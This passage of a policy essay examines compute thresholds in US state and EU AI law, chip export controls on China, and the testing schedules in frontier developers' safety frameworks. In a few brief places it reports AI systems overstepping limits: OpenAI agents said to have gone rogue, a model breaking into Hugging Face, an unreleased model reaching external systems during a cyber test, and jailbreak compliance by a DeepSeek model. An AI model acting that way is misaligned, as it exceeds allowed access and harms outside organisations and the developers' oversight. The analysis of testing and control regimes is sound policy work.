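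The essay gives no figure, but the proposal published with it, Anthropic (2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would catch investor-funded laboratories that a revenue test would miss. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws that Anthropic had supported. The lower threshold would keep models of a given capability above it for about 25 months longer if methods improve threefold a year, the older estimate (log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.10 years), and about 15 months longer at the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

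Anthropic expects the compute threshold to become inadequate. It wrote that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Amodei compares his plan to the certification of aircraft, but the detailed proposal is looser. A covered developer would "regularly engage" an independent evaluator to examine its models and publish a review of its latest risk report, but this work would not be tied to each release. If an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models, or restrict one already in use. None of these remedies limits the training of a larger model, so the proposal uses compute only to determine which developers are tested.

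### OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules

OpenAI's position on state law changed during 2026. By July it supported all three state acts, and in August it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the rules would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier had shown that an OpenAI model could cause such an incident without being on the market.

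On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to concern that AI could speed up its own development, and to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Lehane asked for "mandatory" and "capability-based" regulation, and for Congress to act before it adjourned.

OpenAI's plan for capability-based regulation relies on state laws that use compute thresholds. It wants states to pass matching laws that Congress then adopts, an approach it calls reverse federalism. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the common baseline. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that Congress build on the three laws and require periodic assessments of developers "above specified capability thresholds", but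 it did not specify the thresholds. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, likewise describes the blueprint as codifying recent and pending state laws. If Congress copied the state laws' definitions, 10^26 operations would become the federal compute threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more sharply about when federal law should override state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal, and only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. Google asked the White House in 2025 for federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. Meta has funded political committees that oppose state regulation of AI.

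Critics suspect that large companies want rules that their competitors will find harder to meet. Axios reported the fear that certification would entrench the biggest developers, who already have the lawyers and technical staff for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that well-resourced frontier laboratories already did everything on OpenAI's list. The existing thresholds partly address this concern, since a start-up that trains below 10^26 has no duties under the state laws, and one above it with modest revenue has only light ones. But training runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now.

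### Why a FLOP count misclassifies models

A compute threshold picks out the more dangerous models only if models trained with more compute are more dangerous. This was roughly true while developers spent nearly all their compute on pre-training, but it has become less accurate as they have found other ways to use compute.

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have started with a smaller pre-trained model and used more compute for reinforcement learning, which was producing larger gains. GPT-5 still performed better on most tests. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so this comparison relies on estimates. If the estimates are right, a threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

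The state laws count reinforcement learning, but they leave room for argument about what to include. The model first generates many attempts at each task, and the developer then uses the scores to adjust the weights. Suppose a company uses 6×10^25 operations for pre-training, 4×10^25 for generating attempts and 1×10^25 for adjusting weights. The full total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is covered. If the company treated the attempts as ordinary use of the model, it would report 7×10^25 and the model would not be covered. SB 53 refers only to "computing for" reinforcement learning. The EU Act's recitals are broader and explicitly include the generation of synthetic data in the total.

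None of the counts includes compute used at run time. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that newer reasoning models do better when they have more compute to work on a task. A company could therefore train a model just under the threshold, let it work for hours on each problem, and get results that a larger model answering at once could not match. A regulator could not fix this by adding run-time compute to the total, because a model has no single run-time figure. The amount varies with the task, and customers often choose how much to pay for.

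Distillation is a cheaper way to stay under a compute threshold, because a small model inherits much of a large one's ability without using as much compute. As first introduced in the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act covered any model produced by distilling a frontier model. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still covered distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, which noted that California's law had no explicit equivalent. The 2026 amendment replaced New York's definitions with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how a revenue test replaced the earlier tests based on compute spending, and the distillation clause was removed along with them. OpenAI had urged harmonising the state laws, but doing so removed New York's provision for one of the best-known gaps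 in the compute threshold.

### The defence of the count as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. SB 53 follows that pattern. Once a large developer passes the compute threshold, it has to set its own capability thresholds, test its models against them, and base its safeguards on the results.

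A compute threshold also lets a developer know in advance whether the law covers it. California's legislators require the state's Department of Technology to consider this, along with how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result, when it recommends each year whether to change the law's definitions. Tests of dangerous capabilities currently do badly on all three criteria.

The defence of thresholds as a first filter works well for harmless models that exceed them. The developer of a harmless model above 10^26 operations has to do some paperwork and testing, and under the EU Act it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The defence works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never trigger the later tests. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover more harmless models each year. Some developers' own safety rules count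 effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. A law could do the same, but estimates of the yearly gain from better methods vary so widely that a company could contest any rate a legislature chose.

In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or its number of business users. The three American states' laws give no official the power to designate individual models. SB 53's preamble says that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then decide whether to change the law.

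## Export controls on chips as the compute policy developers endorse

The thresholds in state and European law don't limit how many chips a developer can buy. The firmest limit on compute that frontier developers have asked for is export controls, the American rules that keep advanced AI chips out of China, which restrict Chinese developers rather than themselves. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls, OpenAI has supported controls with varying strength, and Google wants them "balanced". Anthropic and OpenAI now also present the controls as a safety measure, arguing that a long lead over China lets developers be careful.

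### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export licence for which countries. For AI chips it uses total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and BIS has normally refused one. The H100 in the worked example does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most of NVIDIA's chips are made in Taiwan.

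Chipmakers can design products that fall just below a fixed limit. The original rules of October 2022 also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so NVIDIA sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS closed that loophole a year later. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400 for chips of its type.

The H20 is weak at pre-training, the first phase of training, but Anthropic (2025) pointed out in a submission to the White House that it excels at generating text, which reinforcement learning needs a lot of. The export limit was written for pre-training, so it did not cover the kind of training that was growing fastest. The government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, a month after Anthropic asked it to, and relented that summer. In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let NVIDIA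 sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

### The diffusion rule

If export controls cover only China, a Chinese buyer can still order chips through a company in another country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Fortune (2025), only 18 close allies could import chips freely, and even Poland and Israel faced caps. Most countries in the middle tier could import about 50,000 H100s over three years, apart from special authorisations. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

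Orders below 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure the state laws use for a different purpose.

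The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The older controls on China stayed in force.

### What three developers asked for in March 2025

While the diffusion rule was still pending, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March. A week later, OpenAI sent a submission signed by Lehane (2025), and Google sent its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

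| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Control the H20 | Keep the controls, and perhaps add chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning | Names no chip; wants "balanced" controls |
| Diffusion rule | Keep it and lower the 1,700-chip limit | Keep three tiers, move more countries into the top one, end country caps | Says it burdens American cloud companies disproportionately |
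| Smuggling | Require agreements with high-risk countries before they host more than 50,000 American chips; fund BIS | Stricter conditions for countries with a record of diversion; a global ban on Huawei chips | Fund and modernise BIS; speed up licensing |
| Laboratory security | Classified channels to intelligence agencies, standards for training clusters, encryption of weights in use | Classified threat intelligence for companies in a voluntary programme; security rules for data centres abroad | Share threat information; joint research on chip and data-centre security |
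| Energy | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | A transmission-line act, zones with faster permits, priority orders for turbines and transformers | Permitting and transmission reform |

Anthropic objected to the 1,700-chip limit and estimated that an order of that size would cost about $40 million. The chips from one such order would take more than four and a half years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example. Fifteen orders, costing about $600 million, would provide the 25,000 chips that could complete it in 116 days, and no official would have reviewed any of the orders. Anthropic did not propose a new limit and wanted the government's End-User Review Committee to set one.

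The companies disagreed most about the middle tier. Anthropic saw these countries as a route for smugglers, while OpenAI saw them as customers who might otherwise build on Chinese technology. Google supported the security goals of the diffusion rule but criticised the rule itself. Microsoft, which also runs data centres around the world, took a similar position. In a post on the rule that Fortune (2025) compared with the three submissions, its president, Brad Smith, urged the administration to drop the caps. These positions match what each company sells, since Google and Microsoft rent out computing power abroad, whereas Anthropic mainly sells access to its models.

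In April 2025, Anthropic defended the diffusion rule by citing smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly and among live lobsters. NVIDIA accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales".

Anthropic linked chip controls to laboratory security, arguing that a rival that stole one frontier model would gain the product of all the compute the controls had denied it. Anthropic therefore wanted export restrictions on some model weights too. OpenAI was more doubtful, writing that controls on weights, "if any", should not hold back the spread of American models.

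None of the three proposed limiting American compute. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, roughly 150 times the power draw of the worked example. OpenAI made a similar connection when it wrote to OSTP again that October. OpenAI (2025) listed chips, data, talent and energy as the resources the American lead depends on.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the bills of 2026

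In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade in chips, but not $10 billion or $100 billion, and that the most advanced AI would soon need millions of chips. By this reasoning, smuggling a few tens of thousands of chips would not defeat export controls.

Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China, according to *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on US-China competition. At the price per chip that Anthropic gave in 2025, that sum would buy at most about 100,000 H100s, and fewer if they came in complete servers. The alleged diversion is larger than what Amodei considered easy to hide, although investigators did find it.

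Renting American chips may matter more than smuggling them, because renting is legal. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would change that, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

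Three other bills address chips and the machines that make them:

- The Chip Security Act would require some exported chips to support location checks, and licence holders would have to report diversion or tampering. One way to check a location is to time a chip's reply to a known server, since no signal travels faster than light.
- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, parts and servicing, and would press allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits.
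- The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with sales of the chips themselves. Hindustan Times reports that the proposals before Congress would let it review export approvals and potentially block sales that the administration had cleared.

In 2025, with White House support, NVIDIA lobbied successfully against an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on its chips. A year later its position was much weaker. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. It also recounts a scandal over NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

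In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass. By then, NVIDIA had told investors that it had stopped selling H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October.

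### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved

Anthropic's position has been steady since 2023, when Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished models. It has become more willing to make sacrifices for that position. In July 2026 it urged tighter controls and warned that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, in a dispute about chips. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) called the dispute a national security fight. Anthropic publicly supported all three bills.

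OpenAI's lobbying was less consistent. The company kept calling for export controls in its public documents, but in October 2026 congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that it had stopped pushing for them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, counted this silence as a victory for NVIDIA. OpenAI replied that effective controls remained part of its strategy. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it backed tighter controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, connects the change with a new policy blueprint in which OpenAI argues that keeping the chip advantage lets American developers pace frontier development responsibly and gives allied governments time to strengthen oversight.

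### Two reasons for wanting a lead

OpenAI's new argument differs from the usual case for export controls, which concerns national power. Amodei made the usual case in his essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had just alarmed investors. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that cheaper training methods would not change this because companies spend whatever they save on training better models.

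China would therefore have such AI only if it got the chips. If it did, he foresaw a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead militarily. If it didn't, he foresaw a "unipolar" world led by the United States and its allies. He said he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI. The essay contains nothing about using the lead to make AI safer.

A year later he made that argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that denying chips to authoritarian states for a few years would give democracies a buffer to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. Laws and industry standards would restrain competition among their own companies. Anthropic's paper on 2028 repeats part of the case, warning that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The paper calls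 for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Export controls make the lead longer than it would otherwise be.
2. Companies that could slow down without losing the lead actually do so.
3. They use the time for safety work.
4. That work can be finished before the lead runs out.

The aim of national advantage requires only that the controls work. It also conflicts with the aim of safety once the lead exists, because every month a company spends on caution shortens its lead by a month. Amodei's 2025 essay suggested that a temporary lead might become permanent if AI systems helped to build still smarter ones. To make its lead permanent this way, the leader would have to start such self-improvement early, which is the step a cautious developer has most reason to delay. A government that sought the controls for military reasons could object to using any of the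 lead for caution.

### Do the controls slow China?

China has far fewer chips than America. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have 4 per cent of the total computing power of NVIDIA's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. It cites another estimate that if America tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic also reports that executives at Chinese laboratories blame export controls for their shortage of chips. Their statements are useful evidence because they have little to gain by admitting this publicly. But Anthropic chose the examples, and it competes with the companies that the controls restrict.

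The effect on models is smaller than the effect on chips. In early 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in 2026 at four to eight months. The two figures measure different things, but they provide no evidence that the capability gap has grown with the chip gap.

On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 11 times the compute is worth about 0.40 with methods held fixed. GPT-5, released 29 months after GPT-4, scored 1.05 higher, a gain of about 0.036 a month. At that rate, an 11-fold compute advantage would be worth about 11 months of progress, or between 8 and 13 months across the fit's uncertainty range. Doubling the advantage to 22 times would add only about three months.

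By the same arithmetic, a 12-month lead would need about 13 times the compute, and a 24-month lead nearly 180 times. Chips alone therefore look sufficient to reach the lower end of Anthropic's target but not the upper end. These figures are rough because they assume one developer could use all of a country's chips for training. In both countries, several companies share the chips and use many of them to serve customers.

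Anthropic would reply that compute is also needed for the experiments that produce better methods, so an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in algorithms. If so, the lead could exceed these estimates. It has not done so yet, which Anthropic blames on smuggling, rented chips and distillation. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that talented Chinese researchers can stay close with fewer chips. DeepSeek is weak evidence for either view, because Amodei thought it had not been much shorter of resources than American companies.

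The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, goes further and argues that the controls do not meaningfully slow China, according to Just Security's comparison of the 2025 submissions. Other critics worry that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers heavily for years before the controls began. Neither side can settle the question, because nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited access to American chips. The controls have probably delayed Chinese laboratories by some months, but have not stopped them from following closely.

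### Has anyone spent a lead on caution?

In the clearest case, a proposal published on 30 November 2026, Amodei again argued for stricter export controls on the grounds that they give American companies room for caution. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report by the Greek technology news site InfoCom, adds that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would let the company protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

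A six-week delay uses up between a sixth and a third of a lead of four to eight months. It is less clear whether export controls made the delay possible, because a company that delays a model loses ground first to other American companies, which can buy the same chips. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, yet Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference may reflect a cautious first trial, or Anthropic may be able to accept a long wait only if its American competitors have to wait too.

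An earlier example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. In this case a lead improved safety by giving defenders time to repair their software, though it did not provide time to make the model itself more trustworthy.

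There is more evidence that companies and politicians use the race with China to argue for less caution. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI described the American lead as narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state safety rules for frontier models, such as those in California's SB 1047, arguing in part that Chinese companies could escape such rules more easily. Trump has also argued for lighter regulation by citing the danger of China catching up. A longer lead would weaken that argument, as Anthropic says. But politicians can cite China however long the lead is, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many months of lead would justify slowing down.

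The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up with American AI companies. Those companies can use that year only if they act together. Export controls can protect their lead from China, but only an agreement or a law binding all of them would keep one company from using the year to overtake another.

### Misuse, rivalry and loss of control

The March 2025 requests mostly concern how people might misuse AI. Anthropic asked the government to preserve its AI Safety Institute and to test models for biological and cyber risks, OpenAI listed weapons and espionage, and Google proposed tests in much the same areas. Just one of Anthropic's requests dealt with AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and it was only for a study of the security that "highly agentic models" might need.

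The case against Chinese models also emphasises misuse. Anthropic's 2028 paper cites a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. It also notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. These findings are good reasons to worry about criminals using Chinese models, but they don't show whether an American model would remain under its developer's control.

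Export controls restrict the wrong party if the concern is loss of control. If more compute makes a model harder to control, the first dangerous one will most likely come from whoever has the most compute. The policy aims to ensure that this is an American company, and it doesn't limit that company's training runs. A company that doesn't know how to align a very capable model gains little from building it a year before anyone else. The controls would still do some good if they reduced the number of laboratories able to build such a model, or if the leading company used its extra months to work out how to align it.

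Amodei's November 2026 proposal answers part of this criticism by combining export controls with domestic rules, which would also apply to Anthropic. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, developers would assess the risks of models they train and use internally, and the authorities could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The domestic rules would address loss of control, and the export controls would make those rules practical.

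## Compute in the developers' own safety frameworks and research agendas

The authorities in Amodei's proposal could stop training when a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. Developers already have a private version of this rule in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous capabilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits these frameworks with laying a foundation for the European, California and New York laws.

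A safety framework works only if the developer tests often enough. A model becomes more capable throughout training, and a serious test of a dangerous capability takes a long time, partly because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first. Under the early frameworks, developers used effective compute to decide when to test next.

### The first testing rules

Anthropic (2023) wrote the most detailed rule into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

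Anthropic promised to test for the next level's capabilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

The tests for autonomy would use tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning sign. If Anthropic already had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, it would activate them and continue. Otherwise it would stop training, under a pledge that it dropped in 2026, and investigate:

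- If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write new ones before resuming.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would wait for the safeguards.
- If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI would score each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

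In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, its staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, and their revised forecast puts the next model at the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. Counting FLOP would not reveal this greater danger, because nobody has used more compute than planned.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, set the widest interval. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The tests would show whether a model was approaching a "critical capability level", such as the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological weapon. If a model came close before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause its development or deployment, or add other protections.

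### How long the intervals last

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is the older estimate. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. The time it takes to grow by a factor *m* is 12 × ln *m* ÷ ln 15 months, so a fourfold increase takes 12 × 1.386 ÷ 2.708, or about six months. The faster rates of efficiency growth from earlier sections shorten all the intervals:

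| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | OpenAI's interval (2×) | Anthropic's interval (4×) | Google DeepMind's interval (6×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 6× | 30× | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 10× | 50× | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |

At any of these rates, the three-month tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be due before effective compute had grown enough to trigger a test. Compute triggers matter more when a developer starts a much larger training run, because effective compute then grows far faster than the yearly average.

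Suppose the 116-day run of 10^26 FLOP follows a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the developer's methods have become three times as efficient since then. The new model will finish with 30 times the effective compute of the old one. If effective compute rises in proportion to the FLOP spent, the new model will match the old one on about day 4. Tests will then be due on about days 8, 15, 31 and 62 under OpenAI's rule, days 15 and 62 under Anthropic's, and day 23 under Google DeepMind's. A developer that relied only on a three-month calendar might first test the model on day 90, when it already had 23 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

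### The safety buffer

Anthropic wanted its tests to detect warning signs before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would show these signs at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is less than the buffer, training could continue while the tests ran.

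In the worst case, the old model in the example falls just short of showing the warning signs. The new model reaches four times the old one's effective compute on day 15 and becomes dangerous at six times, on day 23. Anthropic would have about eight days to finish its tests and act on the results before it had to interrupt the run.

Google DeepMind's plan left no safety margin between tests. It wanted its tests to flag any model within a sixfold increase in effective compute of a critical capability level, but it also planned to test only once per sixfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could therefore be at the critical level when the next round of tests began. To gain a margin, the company would have had to make its tests more sensitive or test more often.

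These buffers also required a developer to predict how much more effective compute a model would need before it became dangerous. After a year's experience, Anthropic found that its methods could not predict this confidently and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, according to its record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It relied instead on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", but said that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

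### A capability score in units of compute

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company measured it by tracking how model capabilities scale, for example through cross-entropy loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Suppose a developer plots loss against training FLOP for several models trained with last year's methods. It then trains a new model with 3×10^25 FLOP, and the new model matches the loss of an older one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The new model's effective compute is therefore 10^26 FLOP. Because this figure comes from test results, the compute trigger is a capability score expressed in units of compute.

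Google DeepMind described a similar calculation that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. It estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI did not define effective compute in its 2023 framework.

A measure based on predicting text works best for pre-training, which trains a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. This was a serious weakness by 2025, because developers were getting large gains from reinforcement learning. The calendar rule would cover a model improved this way, as would a rule requiring tests before every major release.

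### What replaced the compute triggers

Anthropic relaxed the time limit first. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It kept the trigger for a fourfold increase in effective compute. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out another if so. The critic who described this procedure wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months, because "routinely" set no deadline for the check itself.

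Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. In the same discussion, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this, saying that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. Testing more often would not have helped, because each test would have underestimated the model in the same way.

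Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still used the two-step procedure, with separate sections for preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. Updates between the regular reports can cover individual models.

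OpenAI moved away from compute, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no doubling rule. The framework applies to releases that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold, and it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that reaching a "High" or "Critical" threshold triggers safeguards but that the framework does not discuss the tests in detail. OpenAI now handles legal compute thresholds in a separate document for complying with regulation, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which states that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework again after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety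 Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold interval when it revised its framework in February 2025. It now intends to test its most powerful models regularly and to test any model that seems exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. In 2026 it added an earlier warning stage, in which a model that reaches a "tracked capability level" prompts an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it reaches a critical level. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this one of the update's two main changes.

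The newer rules make sense if effective compute has become a poor guide to capability. But the old compute triggers usefully brought tests closer together when progress sped up, and developers gave that up by switching to a calendar.

### Effective compute as a measure of acceleration

Anthropic still uses the idea of effective compute, though for a different purpose. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that automates AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include such automation. Dramatic acceleration means progress at at least twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

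Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Testing on a fixed schedule is risky at that pace. At the normal rate, effective compute grows threefold in six months, well within the old sixfold buffer. At the doubled rate it grows ninefold, so a model could pass a test with the full buffer intact and become dangerous before the next one.

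The extra growth need not come from extra chips. In 2023 OpenAI's example of research ability at its critical level was an AI that finds and confirms a twofold improvement in compute efficiency without human help. Two such discoveries would equal a fourfold rise in effective compute, enough to trigger a test under Anthropic's original rule, but an inspector counting chips would not detect the increase.

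Developers can also examine a new method before they use it in training. According to Amodei's November 2026 account of Anthropic's delay, reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is doing this with significant algorithmic advances, to assess whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. This resembles OpenAI's old rule about algorithmic breakthroughs, except that the check comes before the training run.

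Measuring acceleration is harder than measuring compute. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without automation, then decide whether automation or something else, such as more staff or chips, caused the difference. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, which was then defined differently. It also said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

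### Google DeepMind's research agenda

A safety framework sets rules for models a company is about to build. A research agenda explains how its researchers hope to make later models safe, and there compute mostly appears as an assumption about the future. The fullest example is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), in which Rohin Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach. They consider harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole and divide them into four areas:

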